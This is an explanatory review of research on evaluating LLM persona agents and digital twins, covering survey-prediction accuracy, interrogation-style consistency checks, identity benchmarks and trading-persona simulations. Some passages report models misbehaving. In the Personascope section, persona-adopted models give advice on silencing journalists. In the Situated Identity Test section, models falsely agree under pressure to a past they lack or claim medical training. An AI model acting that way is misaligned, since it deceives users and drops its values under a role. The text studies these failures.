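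Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't, because correlation depends on the order of people's answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control as 2 and 4. Their demographic twins both answer 3, so each is wrong by one point. Their full twins answer 3 and 5, so each is still wrong by one point, but the right person now has the higher score. Twins like these could help a library decide which residents to contact first about a campaign, but they would be a poor guide to how strongly each resident feels.

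The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented. The Stanford team ran a similar check and found that rich data was enough to make agents resemble the individual more than a generic model. Its demographic agents agreed with the generic model 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, while agents with interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

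The twins in the Columbia study also erred in consistent directions. Compared with their human counterparts, they expressed more trust in other people, were more accepting of hiring algorithms and answered more factual questions correctly. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

### Correlating across people and across questions

The Stanford study's main correlations are much higher than 0.20. For the five personality traits, they reach 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with the survey answers added. Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford team calculated correlations across each person's answers to different questions, while their own study calculated them across different people's answers to the same question.

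The following invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, show how much this matters. Each cell gives the person's answer, then the agent's.

| Statement | Joan | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries are useful | 9, 8 | 8, 9 | 7, 8 |
| The council is honest | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 6, 5 |
| Local taxes are too low | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |

Across the statements in a column, each agent's answers correlate closely with its person's, at 0.96 to 0.99, but this is mostly because everyone likes libraries and nobody wants higher taxes. Across the people in a row, the correlation is exactly 0 for every statement, so the agents' answers provide no information about who likes libraries more or trusts the council less.

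The Stanford data show the same contrast. For personality traits, the correlation between the interview agents and the real people was 0.83 when calculated across each person's traits, but 0.56 when calculated across people. For the economic games, it fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The correlation between people's own first and second responses also fell, from 0.95 to 0.86 for personality and from 0.90 to 0.44 for the games, so part of the agents' drop reflects people's own inconsistency.

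Correlating across questions shows whether an agent's answers follow the same general pattern as the person's. A researcher who wants to know which residents will vote for the closure needs to correlate across people instead.

### Why the two studies reached different results

The method of calculation explains only part of the disagreement. When correlations are calculated across people in both studies, the Stanford figure for personality falls to 0.56, still well above the Columbia average of 0.20.

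Model quality does not convincingly explain the difference between the Stanford and Columbia results. In the Stanford study, Opus 5.5 was more accurate than GPT-4o, but it improved the agents given only demographic data almost as much as the others. With both models, adding interviews and survey answers together raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over demographics alone. Since GPT-4o's accuracy rose this much, the Columbia team's GPT-4.1 could probably use rich personal data too. The Columbia team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but its best correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with randomness set to zero.

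Interviews don't seem to explain the difference between the Stanford and Columbia results either, because survey answers alone worked just as well in the Stanford study. How closely the personal data relate to the questions may matter more. The Stanford agents with survey answers used part of a survey to predict the rest of it. When predicting someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, the agent could see the person's answer to the same question about teenagers. The Columbia twins had to use personality and reasoning tests to predict whether someone would share a particular article.

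Results from conventional statistical models support this explanation. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model for each outcome, using other people's answers to the same question and all the data given to the twins. Even with 650 people in the training data, the average correlation stayed below 0.29. In the Stanford study, a similar model matched 72.6% of survey answers, about the same as the best prompted agents. The personal data therefore seem to have been much more informative about the Stanford questions than about the Columbia ones, whichever method was used.

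The clearest evidence comes from within the Stanford study, where the benefit of interviews depended on what the agents had to predict. With the same model and interviews, the agents were much better than demographics-only agents at predicting survey answers, but no better at predicting behaviour in the economic games.

The model's familiarity with the questions may also have helped. The General Social Survey has run for decades, so a model has probably learned which answers tend to go together. In the Columbia study, the twins reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. Neither team has separated the effect of familiarity from that of relevance. That would require asking the Stanford participants and their agents the Columbia questions.

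In Joan's case, a good score on survey questions would not show that the agent can predict what the real librarian will do in a dispute at the reading desk.

### Predicting how a person's beliefs would change

Most of these tests measure what a person thinks or would do now. The council might instead want to know whether the librarian would accept the closure if a mobile library replaced the branch. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions with 54 people on three policy topics: healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning.

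Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then said how their views would change under new conditions, for example if a camera system kept footage for only two days and staff checked it only after a problem. A chatbot interviewed them about their reasoning. The models read the interview and predicted both the person's current beliefs and the changed ones. For changed beliefs, a prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on the five-point scale or two points on the ten-point scale.

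| Source of the predictions | Current beliefs | Changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Participants two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

By the same calculation, the best model closed 62% of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and the retest for current beliefs, but only 38% for changed beliefs. Several models, including GPT-5-mini, predicted changed beliefs no better than always guessing the most common answer, although their errors were smaller. Adding a memory architecture like the simulated town's did not help.

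The models' main error was to predict no change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change, but it scored 89% on the direction of change. An agent playing the librarian might therefore oppose the closure whatever the council offered. This consistency would look like a strength in a test that rewarded sticking to the persona.

Li and colleagues then tested which information the models used. GPT-4o correctly predicted 63.1% of changed beliefs when given the person's own interview on the same topic, 44.6% when given their interview on a different topic, and 39.3% when given another person's interview on the same topic. The last figure is slightly worse than random guessing. The researchers conclude that models link statements within a topic but do not form a general picture of how the person reasons. The poor result with other people's interviews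 shows that the personal details mattered. The drop between topics is harder to interpret, because a person may weigh privacy heavily when thinking about cameras and hardly at all when thinking about housing, and even a close friend might struggle to predict one view from the other.

The retest figures are also imprecise because they come from only 13 people. Participants reported how they expected a new condition to affect their opinion, which may differ from how they would react if it happened. The librarian might say that a mobile library would change her mind but still protest when the branch closed.

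## Questioning an agent about who it is

An evaluator can compare an agent with a real person only if that person has answered the same questions. An invented companion doesn't represent a real person, and a company that buys simulated customers may never meet the people they represent. The evaluator can still question the agent and check its answers against each other, against its written identity and against public facts.

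### Why one questionnaire is weak evidence

The quickest method is to give the agent a personality questionnaire. If Joan, whose prompt describes her as impatient, rates "I am patient with others" at 1 out of 5, her answer fits her persona. But it may show only that the model can turn that description into a number.

How an evaluator asks can also change the result. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that the same model got significantly different scores on three equivalent wordings of the same test. Those models are long out of date, but *ActTraitBench* (2026) summarises later work in which models agreed with conflicting statements and often gave different answers when retested. Most such tests also put each item in a separate conversation. *CAPE* (2025) instead keeps earlier answers in the conversation, as in an interview, and varies the wording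 of the items, the order of the options and the model's randomness.

Steady answers can also be misleading. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. The agents rated their own symptoms from 0 to 36, and three model judges rated what the agents had said on a matching scale. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-ratings of agents with severe symptoms rose by 0.2 points, while the judges' ratings fell by 3.5. In a separate experiment with no persona, the models gave themselves an average of 14.7, but the judges rated their writing 2.2, which indicates almost no symptoms. The judges agreed closely with five psychologists on 20 short texts, but nobody repeated this check on the 18-turn conversations.

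An agent's answers about a specific action predict its behaviour better than its answers about general traits, but mostly within one conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in tasks such as a risky card game, then gave them the tasks. With a test of implicit bias excluded, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40, about as strongly as they do in people. Scores on broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation between intentions and behaviour disappeared for most models. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

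*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested whether self-reports fail to match behaviour because personality tests describe people rather than models. It used a questionnaire based on how models differ from one another. Self-reports still failed to match behaviour, except on how wordy the models were.

### Chained questions and checks against the web

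A false identity is easier to expose with follow-up questions than with a form. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICON*, took this idea from a declassified American report on how the Hungarian secret police interrogated people. Their software runs the interview in four steps:

1. It asks ten opening questions from an international survey, on matters such as year of birth, work and children.
2. It asks 40 further questions, each of which builds on earlier answers. If Joan says that she ran the branch for thirty years, the software might ask when she took over and then who had the job before her.
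3. During these questions, it picks out places and organisations that the agent mentions and looks them up on the web. It asks the agent to confirm that it has found the right one, so that a namesake does not count against the agent.
4. It repeats the ten opening questions.

A model judge then scores the transcript for three kinds of consistency. Internal consistency combines how often the agent gives a real answer with how rarely it contradicts itself:

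cooperativeness = turns with a substantive answer ÷ all turns

non-contradiction = 1 − (replies that contradict earlier ones ÷ turns after the first substantive answer)

internal consistency = 2 × cooperativeness × non-contradiction ÷ (cooperativeness + non-contradiction)

The last formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The judge compares each reply with everything the agent has said so far, because some contradictions involve several statements. One agent gave its spouse's name, later said that this person had died in 2004, and later still dated the marriage to 2018, which are statements that conflict only when all three are combined.

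External consistency has the same form. Coverage is the share of turns that contain something the software can look up, and non-refutation is the average share of confirmed claims that the web evidence does not contradict:

external consistency = 2 × coverage × non-refutation ÷ (coverage + non-refutation)

Retest consistency is simpler:

retest consistency = repeated questions with matching answers ÷ all repeated questions

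Kim and colleagues interviewed ten agents from each of eight groups and gave 63 people the same interview. One group came from the commercial service Character.ai and played real public figures. Two groups, OpenCharacter and the agents that Abdulhai and colleagues trained for consistency, ran on models fine-tuned to play personas. The other five used prompts or retrieval with Gemini 3 Flash, including a group built from Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind the Columbia twins.

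| Group | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
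| Twin-2K-500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Trained for consistency | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The agents trained for consistency contradicted themselves less often than people did, with a non-contradiction rate of 0.96 against 0.94. But they gave substantive answers in only 20% of turns, and many of their other replies had nothing to do with the question. Their overall score in the table is 0.31, against 0.90 for people. Putting the group's averages into the formula gives 2 × 0.20 × 0.96 ÷ (0.20 + 0.96) = 0.33 instead, because Kim and colleagues scored each agent before averaging.

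A reply that ignores the question seldom contradicts anything, so it usually counts as a success in the non-contradiction rate. If all of these agents' contradictions came in their substantive answers, about 20% of those answers contained a contradiction (0.04 ÷ 0.20), compared with 7% for people by the same calculation.

The result shows that an interview can be useless even when the contradiction rate is low, but it is not a fair test of the training. Abdulhai and colleagues had trained a small Llama model for casual chat, teaching and therapy, while five of the other groups ran on a stronger model. Kim and colleagues point out that both of the lowest-scoring groups were fine-tuned, but their weaker underlying models may explain much of the low scores.

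The external score also has a weakness, because it rewards naming things that the software can look up. Character.ai's agents scored higher than people, 0.71 to 0.66, because they named more such things, even though more of their claims conflicted with information on the web. A person who answers a question about her childhood with a memory of her grandmother's kitchen lowers her coverage, because the software can't look that memory up.

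### Agents that are more consistent than people

Four of the eight groups had a non-contradiction rate of 0.97 or 0.98, above the human rate of 0.94. Evasion does not fully explain this. Nemotron's agents answered 71% of the questions, and even if all their contradictions were in those answers, the contradiction rate would be about 4%, compared with 7% for people. People misremember dates, answer carelessly and correct themselves, while these agents work from a written profile.

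Fewer contradictions are better if the purpose is to find agents that are safe to build on, which is how Kim and colleagues treat them. If the purpose is realism, the target is the human score, and an agent can miss it by being more consistent than people are. An evaluator of Joan could report the difference between her rate and the human rate, along with the kinds of mistake she makes. A widow who gets her wedding date wrong by a year is believable, whereas some agents in the study changed their year of birth from 1999 to 1944 within one conversation.

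The human figures are not exact targets either. Some people lost marks on the repeated questions for replies such as "I already answered that", which the judge counted as inconsistent. Many participants were Korean and most were in their twenties to forties, so people Joan's age might score differently. Being asked fifty pointed questions also puts people under a kind of pressure that few face in ordinary life.

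Giving the same answers within one conversation should be easy, since the earlier answers are still in the prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore also repeated the questions in a new session. DeepPersona's agents gave matching answers 92% of the time, the Twin-2K-500 agents 79% and the agents trained for consistency 31%.

Eight agents, one from each group, also faced whole interviews on a single topic, such as their job. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 to about 0.6. Some agents stopped giving proper answers. Others invented details missing from their profiles and later contradicted those details. Agents with broader profiles did better.

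PICON covers only facts. Kim and colleagues leave out manner, values and personality because people can hold attitudes that seem to conflict without contradicting themselves. If Joan had turned into a patient, obliging assistant, she could still get a perfect score as long as she kept her facts straight.

### Recalling, composing and enacting an identity

PICON needs no description of the agent. When there is one, an evaluator can check whether the agent lives up to it. PAI-Bench, the benchmark that Zhao and Zhao built for their invented identities, starts from an identity contract, a written record of what should stay true of the agent and who may change it. A contract for Joan would contain:

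- her name and other core facts;
- her origins and relationships, including her late husband;
- her commitments, such as the lift to the eye clinic;
- her values, and which one wins when two conflict;
- her habits, such as cutting short people who waste her time;
- the rules for changing any of this, so that a visitor cannot rename her by insisting.

Zhao and Zhao distinguish three things an agent can do with such a contract. Recall means giving a single fact when asked, such as what Joan promised her neighbour. Composition means combining several facts into a suitable self-description, for example when a new volunteer asks Joan who she is. Enactment means using the identity to decide what to do in a new situation. If the council moves its meeting to the morning of the clinic appointment, Joan has to choose between the library and her promise, and she should choose as her values require without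 reciting them.

The benchmark has 32 test questions or conversations for each of 16 identities. Zhao and Zhao ran it on three versions of GPT-5.6, which gave 1,536 responses. All 48 direct answers named the "parent" identity, but only one of the 48 self-portraits did, so the models could recall this detail but rarely included it when composing a self-portrait. They included other details more often: 42 self-portraits gave the agent's term of address for its collaborator, 39 gave the label of the software it ran on, and 14 gave the agent's own name.

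More explicit wording brought back most of the missing facts, so the agents seem to have had those facts but read the question differently from the researchers. In another experiment on eight of the identities, Zhao and Zhao kept the original question but changed the software's label in the start-up text. The agents then gave their own name in seven self-portraits instead of one, but still never mentioned the parent.

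Remembering the contract well did not guarantee that an agent would act on it, and how well agents did so depended on the model. On the eight fully synthetic identities, the version called Luna scored 76% for recall and 56% for behaviour that followed from its identity. Sol scored 78% for recall and 80% for behaviour.

These percentages depend on the judge, while the counts of names come from a plain text search. Zhao and Zhao had two models grade the same 768 responses. Claude Opus 5's grades averaged 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's, and the two gave the same grade only 48% of the time. A developer who changed judges between two versions of an agent could mistake this gap for a real decline. The judges also sometimes gave credit to answers that should have scored zero for breaking a rule. Enforcing some of those rules lowered Astra's averages by 3 to 7 points.

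The agents all ran on one company's models, each condition had one response, and no people took part, so there is no human score to use as a target. Zhao and Zhao also chose their main judge after seeing some of its grades. The benchmark shows that an agent can perform differently on recall, composition and enactment, but not how often this happens in agents generally.

### Measuring stability and recovery

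Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, add the question of whether an agent can find its way back after something has knocked it off course. They define five measures, here applied to Joan:

| Measure | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Identifiability | How many fresh copies of Joan give the expected name and role |
| Continuity | How often she correctly uses something from earlier in the session |
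| Consistency | How often reworded versions of a question get equivalent answers |
| Persistence | How little her account of herself changes from one session to the next |
| Recovery | How far corrections bring her back after a disturbance |

The recovery score compares how far the agent is from its original state before and after the corrections:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the original after correction ÷ distance from the original before correction)

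Suppose a visitor persuades Joan that she never worked in a library, and her account of herself moves 0.50 away from the original. If a reminder reduces the distance to 0.10, her recovery is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

The idea is useful, but the measures are crude. Identifiability was 0 in all five worked experiments, which used the small model GPT-4o mini. Perrier and Bennett think a less strict rule for matching answers might have detected some identity. In further tests, agents that failed the identifiability measure could still plan well.

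The persistence formula has a more basic problem, because it divides each change by the largest change between any two of that agent's own sessions. With only two sessions, the single change is also the largest, so a trivial rewording scores about 0, the same as a complete change of character. It would be better to report the distances themselves, although these are distances between texts, and Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that such measures can miss contradictions. They call what they are measuring the agent's "state", but an evaluator who sees only the replies has to infer that state.

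### Two lives behind one profile

All of these tests can give a high score to an agent that has made up a coherent past. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses this by using two different life histories that lead to the same public profile. For example, two women named Joan might both be blunt, widowed, retired librarians of 71, but one spent her honeymoon in Whitby and the other in Cork. An agent that knows only the profile cannot tell which Joan it is supposed to be.

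He and Yu prove a limit on how well such an agent can do. It receives the same information in both cases, so it has the same chance of saying "Whitby" whichever Joan it represents. Call that chance p, and the chance of saying "Cork" q. No answer is right for both women, so p + q cannot exceed 1, and the average chance of being right is at most one half. With m possible lives, the limit is:

average chance of a correct answer ≤ 1 ÷ m

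The result applies only when the lives require incompatible answers to a question and nothing else in the prompt reveals which life is the right one. A longer profile that mentioned Whitby would remove the limit.

A faithful agent must also lack knowledge that its character would not have. If Joan went to Whitby, she should not describe a hotel in Cork, even though the model could. If someone asks her about heart surgery, she should not claim to have studied it just because the model can answer the question.

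So far there is only a small pilot, with two pairs of lives and 22 questions, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ten questions had different correct answers for the two lives. Agents with only the profile got none of these right, while agents with some form of the life history got 87.5 to 100%. Almost all the profile-only answers fitted neither life, but that group would include an honest "I don't remember", so the zero doesn't necessarily mean that the agents invented memories.

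The models made other mistakes even when He and Yu gave them exactly the relevant evidence from their histories. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed under pressure that it had attended a conference that was not in its history, and Claude Opus 5 explained some biochemistry and claimed to have learned it in medical training. The scoring was also fragile, since correcting the software changed 69 of 384 verdicts. He and Yu plan a suite of 10,000 questions but have not yet run it.

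This kind of test depends on a complete record. The author of a fictional character such as Joan can declare that her file lists every trip she ever took, so a trip missing from the file did not happen. Interviews with a real librarian don't provide such a list, so an evaluator could not call a story told by her digital twin false just because she had never mentioned it. The answers also can't show how an agent came by its history, since an agent with its own memory and one that receives the relevant page of its file before every question could both pass.

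### How deeply an agent adopts a persona

*Personascope*, which Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, compares an agent's statements about itself with changes in its behaviour. It has 30 items and two main scores from 0 to 1. Adoption depth measures whether the agent identifies as the character and keeps doing so when asked to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far its answers to moral and safety questions move towards harm.

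The researchers turned GPT-4.1 into the villain Voldemort in four ways. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort in much the same words.

| How they created the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning that takes effect only with special tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| A short instruction | 0.99 | 0.64 |

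Asking how a leader could silence critical journalists revealed a difference between the versions that asking "Who are you?" would not have. The version built from examples refused to help, while the others gave advice.

Depth here means persistence in the replies, and an agent may persist because it was instructed to. When GPT-4.1's only instruction was "You are Lord Voldemort", it still scored 0.85 for adoption, but its value drift fell to 0.18, so most of the change in conduct came from the request to answer in character.

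A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave nearly the same scores for the four versions, but the results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When one item asked a fine-tuned model to step out of character, the model gave the expected answer 80% of the time to a leading question and never to an open one. Berczi and colleagues now use open questions for their main results. Most of the other configurations had only eight responses per question, so small differences between them mean little.

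The value score would also need rewriting for Joan. A persona based on Marie Curie scored near zero for drift even when the model adopted it fully, because the items test for harmful conduct and Curie had no reason to do harm. The same items would not detect Joan's bluntness or her loyalty to the library. To find out whether these traits affect her conduct, an evaluator has to put her in situations where a blunt, loyal librarian would act differently from the default assistant.

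## Checking whether the persona governs what the agent does

Models' self-reports also match their behaviour poorly outside personality tests. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically act in everyday tasks and compared their answers with what they did. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour in 50.9% of cases, compared with 33.3% for random answers. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), when models had only a description of a situation, their statements about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. In another comparison, a model's own answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. The models therefore seem to describe AI systems in general more than themselves.

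Those models had no personas, but assigning one doesn't close the gap. *ActTraitBench* uses 11 scenarios in which people's choices tracked their own answers to a personality questionnaire. In most of the 14 models it tested, an assigned persona showed more consistently in questionnaire answers than in decisions. The benchmark scores both on the same scale and calculates:

gap = average over five traits of (self-report score − behaviour score)²

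People have a gap of 0.445 between their self-reports and their behaviour, so some mismatch is normal. The small model Qwen3-1.7B had a gap of only 0.189, but its self-reports and behaviour both stayed near the middle of the scale. An agent playing Joan could get a similarly small gap by describing herself as neither patient nor impatient and then acting that way.

### Stated preferences and later conversations

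Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether agents' views in a survey predict how they behave in conversation. The procedure had four steps:

1. The researchers chose nine topics, ranging from Coca-Cola versus Pepsi to taxes. They gave each agent an age, gender, region, type of neighbourhood and level of education, and told some agents to take a strong stance.
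2. They surveyed each agent alone to measure its preference on the topic and its openness to persuasion, both from 1 to 5.
3. They paired agents to cover the possible combinations of preference, openness and stance instruction.
4. Each pair discussed the topic, and a model judge rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The analysis used the final rating.

Suppose Joan, surveyed alone, rates both her support for closing the library and her openness at 1. If she then agrees with a neighbour who rates the closure at 5, the survey and the conversation may each look plausible, but they contradict each other. Mooney and colleagues tested six expectations from theories of attitudes and persuasion. The table shows the results for agents running on Gemma-3-12B.

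| Expectation | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with more distant preferences agree less | Agreement fell from 3.76 for identical preferences to 1.90 for opposite ones | Yes |
| More open pairs agree more | They did | Yes |
| Telling opposed agents to take a strong stance lowers agreement | It was 0.20 higher | No |
| Pairs who share a dislike agree as much as pairs who share a liking | 2.6 for a shared dislike, 4.8 for a shared liking | No |
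| With identical preferences, the topic makes no difference | The topic shifted agreement by up to 0.71 | No |
| Among opposed pairs, the least open agree least | They agreed most | No |

The researchers tested nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Most met the first two expectations, but no more than one met any of the other four.

An earlier version of the study found that agents hardly ever disagreed. Pairs with opposite preferences averaged about 3.6, and fewer than 1% of conversations scored below 3. The 1.90 in the revised version shows that this is not true of agents in general. The researchers changed both the agents' model and the judge, so either change could explain the difference.

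A simulation in which the most stubborn opponents agree most is hard to defend. The effect of the topic is weaker evidence against the simulation, because two people who both dislike a tax may want different alternatives, while two people who both like Pepsi have little to argue about. The judge may also have mistaken shared complaints for disagreement, which would lower the scores of pairs with a shared dislike. Comparing the agents with people who took the same surveys and had the same conversations would help settle these doubts.

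### Three investors and 102 trading days

A persona might influence one conversation and then stop mattering. The enactment questions in Zhao and Zhao's PAI-Bench also test one decision at a time. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *THEATRON*, instead tested whether a persona keeps influencing an agent's decisions over five months of stock market data. They used three personas:

- The overconfident investor trusts its own judgement, underestimates risk and trades too often.
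- The loss-averse investor feels losses more strongly than gains and tries above all to protect its money.
- The herding investor buys when prices or public sentiment rise and sells when they fall.

Each agent kept one persona for 102 trading days, from 2 January to 30 May 2025, and dealt in either Apple or Tesla shares. Every day it received the share price, recent news, passages from company filings and the result of its previous decision. It then chose to buy, hold or sell. The software calculated the result from the next day's price:

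daily return = position × ln(next price ÷ current price)

The position is 1 for buying, 0 for holding and −1 for selling. It lasts one day, so the agent never accumulates shares. The final day has no next price, which leaves 101 decisions with consequences. The agents explained their decisions, but the explanations did not count towards any score.

Wang and colleagues ran the test on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Some agents received only the description of the persona, some also received a worked example, and others received an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 360 runs, and used another 40 runs without a persona as the baseline.

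The baseline matters because the models behave differently by default. Without a persona, GPT-5.4-mini held on 90% of the days when trading Apple, while Gemini held on 42%. GPT-5.4-mini would therefore look like a cautious investor even if a cautious persona had no effect on it.

Every persona significantly changed the actions of every model, for both companies, when it was given only as a description. The share of days on which overconfident agents bought or sold was 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points higher than the baseline. Herding agents followed the latest price movement 32 to 67 points more often. The researchers expected the loss-averse persona to make agents hold more often after a loss than after a gain, compared with the baseline, but this happened in only two of eight combinations of model and company, and neither result was statistically significant.

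### Stability, separation and entropy

A persona can change how often an agent trades without giving it a recognisable way of trading. To test for this, Wang and colleagues measured three further properties. Within-persona stability is how similar repeated runs of the same persona are. Cross-persona separation is how much runs of different personas differ. Both use the distance between two runs:

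distance = days on which the two runs' actions differ ÷ all days

separation ratio = average distance between runs of different personas ÷ average distance between runs of the same persona

A ratio above 1 means that changing the persona makes more difference than repeating the run. Wang and colleagues also calculated the ratio from the agents' cumulative returns, measuring the difference between two runs as the average daily gap in those returns.

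The third property, action entropy, is how varied the actions in one run are:

entropy = −sum over the actions of (share of days × ln(share of days))

Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and about 1.10 if it buys, holds and sells equally often.

For example, suppose a herding investor has two four-day runs, buy-sell-sell-buy and buy-sell-hold-buy. They differ on one day of the four, so the distance is 0.25. An overconfident investor's runs are buy-buy-sell-sell and buy-buy-buy-sell, which are also 0.25 apart, so the average distance within personas is 0.25. Comparing each overconfident run with each herding run gives distances of 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which average 0.6875. The separation ratio is 0.6875 ÷ 0.25 = 2.75.

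The table repeats the herding investor's runs and shows two other versions of the overconfident investor. B, H and S stand for buy, hold and sell.

| Overconfident investor | Its two runs | Distance within personas | Distance between personas | Ratio | Its average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and fairly stable | BBSS, BBBS | 0.25 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0.63 |
| Always buys | BBBB, BBBB | 0.125 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0 |
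| Erratic | HBSB, BSBH | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.04 |

The investor who always buys gets the highest ratio despite ignoring the market. Its runs are closer to the herding investor's than the first version's are, but they are also identical to each other, which halves the ratio's denominator.

### One repeated action or no stable policy

The same thing happened in the experiment. With only the persona description, Gemini's overconfident investor bought Tesla shares on all 102 days in all five runs and lost 9.05% each time. The investor's entropy was 0, yet the separation ratios for Gemini's three personas were 4.18 for actions and 3.14 for returns. The investor also got the maximum score on the overconfidence check, which counts the days an agent does anything other than hold. But positions last only one day, so buying every day has the same effect as owning the shares throughout, which hardly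 matches the excessive trading in the persona's description.

Conditions with less varied actions tended to have higher separation ratios for returns (rank correlation of −0.72 across 20 conditions).

GPT-5.4-mini's overconfident investor failed in the opposite way. It varied its actions, but five runs with the same persona and the same news about Apple ended anywhere from a loss of 27.26% to a gain of 11.73%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model reacted to each day's news, or to chance, without keeping a stable policy. The spread alone doesn't show that the agent is unrealistic, because nobody knows how much a real overconfident investor's trading would vary if the same five months were repeated.

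No single metric detects both failures. An investor who always buys scores well on stability, and an erratic one scores well on entropy. The separation ratio penalises erratic behaviour but can reward repetition, so an evaluator also has to check what the actions respond to. In a second test on Apple, covering June to October 2025, Gemini's herding investor made identical decisions in all five runs, but those decisions followed the price movement 95% of the time, as the persona calls for.

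Low entropy can also be a good sign, depending on what the evaluator counts. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) had five models play personas in questionnaires, essays, social media posts and chats. For the written tasks, a model judge labelled the character each text conveyed, such as happy or sad. Entropy measured how much these labels varied, so a consistently sad character scored low. Similarly, Joan's actions should vary with her circumstances while her bluntness stays recognisable. The models had trouble expressing antagonistic and careless characters consistently, so bluntness may be one of the harder traits to test.

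Even a consistent trait may not come from the persona. When Reusens and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B only an occupation, its happiness labels had an entropy of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels were slightly more consistent than when they told the model to be happy or sad. They attribute such effects to stereotypes and the models' defaults.

Neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning reliably fixed the problems in *THEATRON*. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 2,202 examples didn't either, and it made the loss-averse investor hold almost every day. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had labelled "hold" as the right answer in 813 of that persona's 816 training and validation examples.

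The differences between personas seem to be real. In 15 of 16 comparisons, they were larger than the effect of rewording the descriptions, and they also appeared with a biotechnology company and in the second Apple period, when the price rose instead of falling. But three simplified personas, four fairly small models and five runs per condition are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. A choice among three actions is also much simpler than Joan's day at the library. Without records from real investors, the test can show whether a persona persists but not whether the behaviour is realistic. It is also designed for personas that should stay fixed, so agents whose states are meant to evolve need different tests.

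### Predicting what real people did

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with the behaviour of real people. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. The 2.12 million records cover videos, live streams, advertisements, shopping and searches. The researchers chose users of different ages, interests and activity levels.

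For each of 6,000 test cases, a model received a user's short profile, part of their history and a description of the current situation. It then predicted what the user did, such as whether they liked a video, how long they watched it or what they wrote to customer service. Three people with master's degrees in engineering made the same kinds of predictions for 100 cases from each setting, using a searchable display of the history.

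Simple accuracy would be misleading here, because users rarely do most of these things. People took the actions in the video test only about 9% of the time, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right 91% of the time. For yes-or-no predictions, Chen and colleagues therefore used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of predicted actions that happened, and recall is the share of real actions the model predicted. The overall score averages four F1 scores, a score for watching time, and a model judge's score for messages.

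| Source of the predictions | Video actions (F1) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | about 16 | – |
| Best model, Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.05 | 44.55 |
| Human predictors | 50.21 | 56.11 |

The human scores come from people predicting strangers' behaviour, so they are not a retest benchmark, which would measure how consistently people repeat their own. These people also missed some patterns, sometimes noticing that a user liked food videos but overlooking that the same user always skipped restaurant reviews. Better models could therefore outscore them, and several of the 11 models tested already have newer versions.

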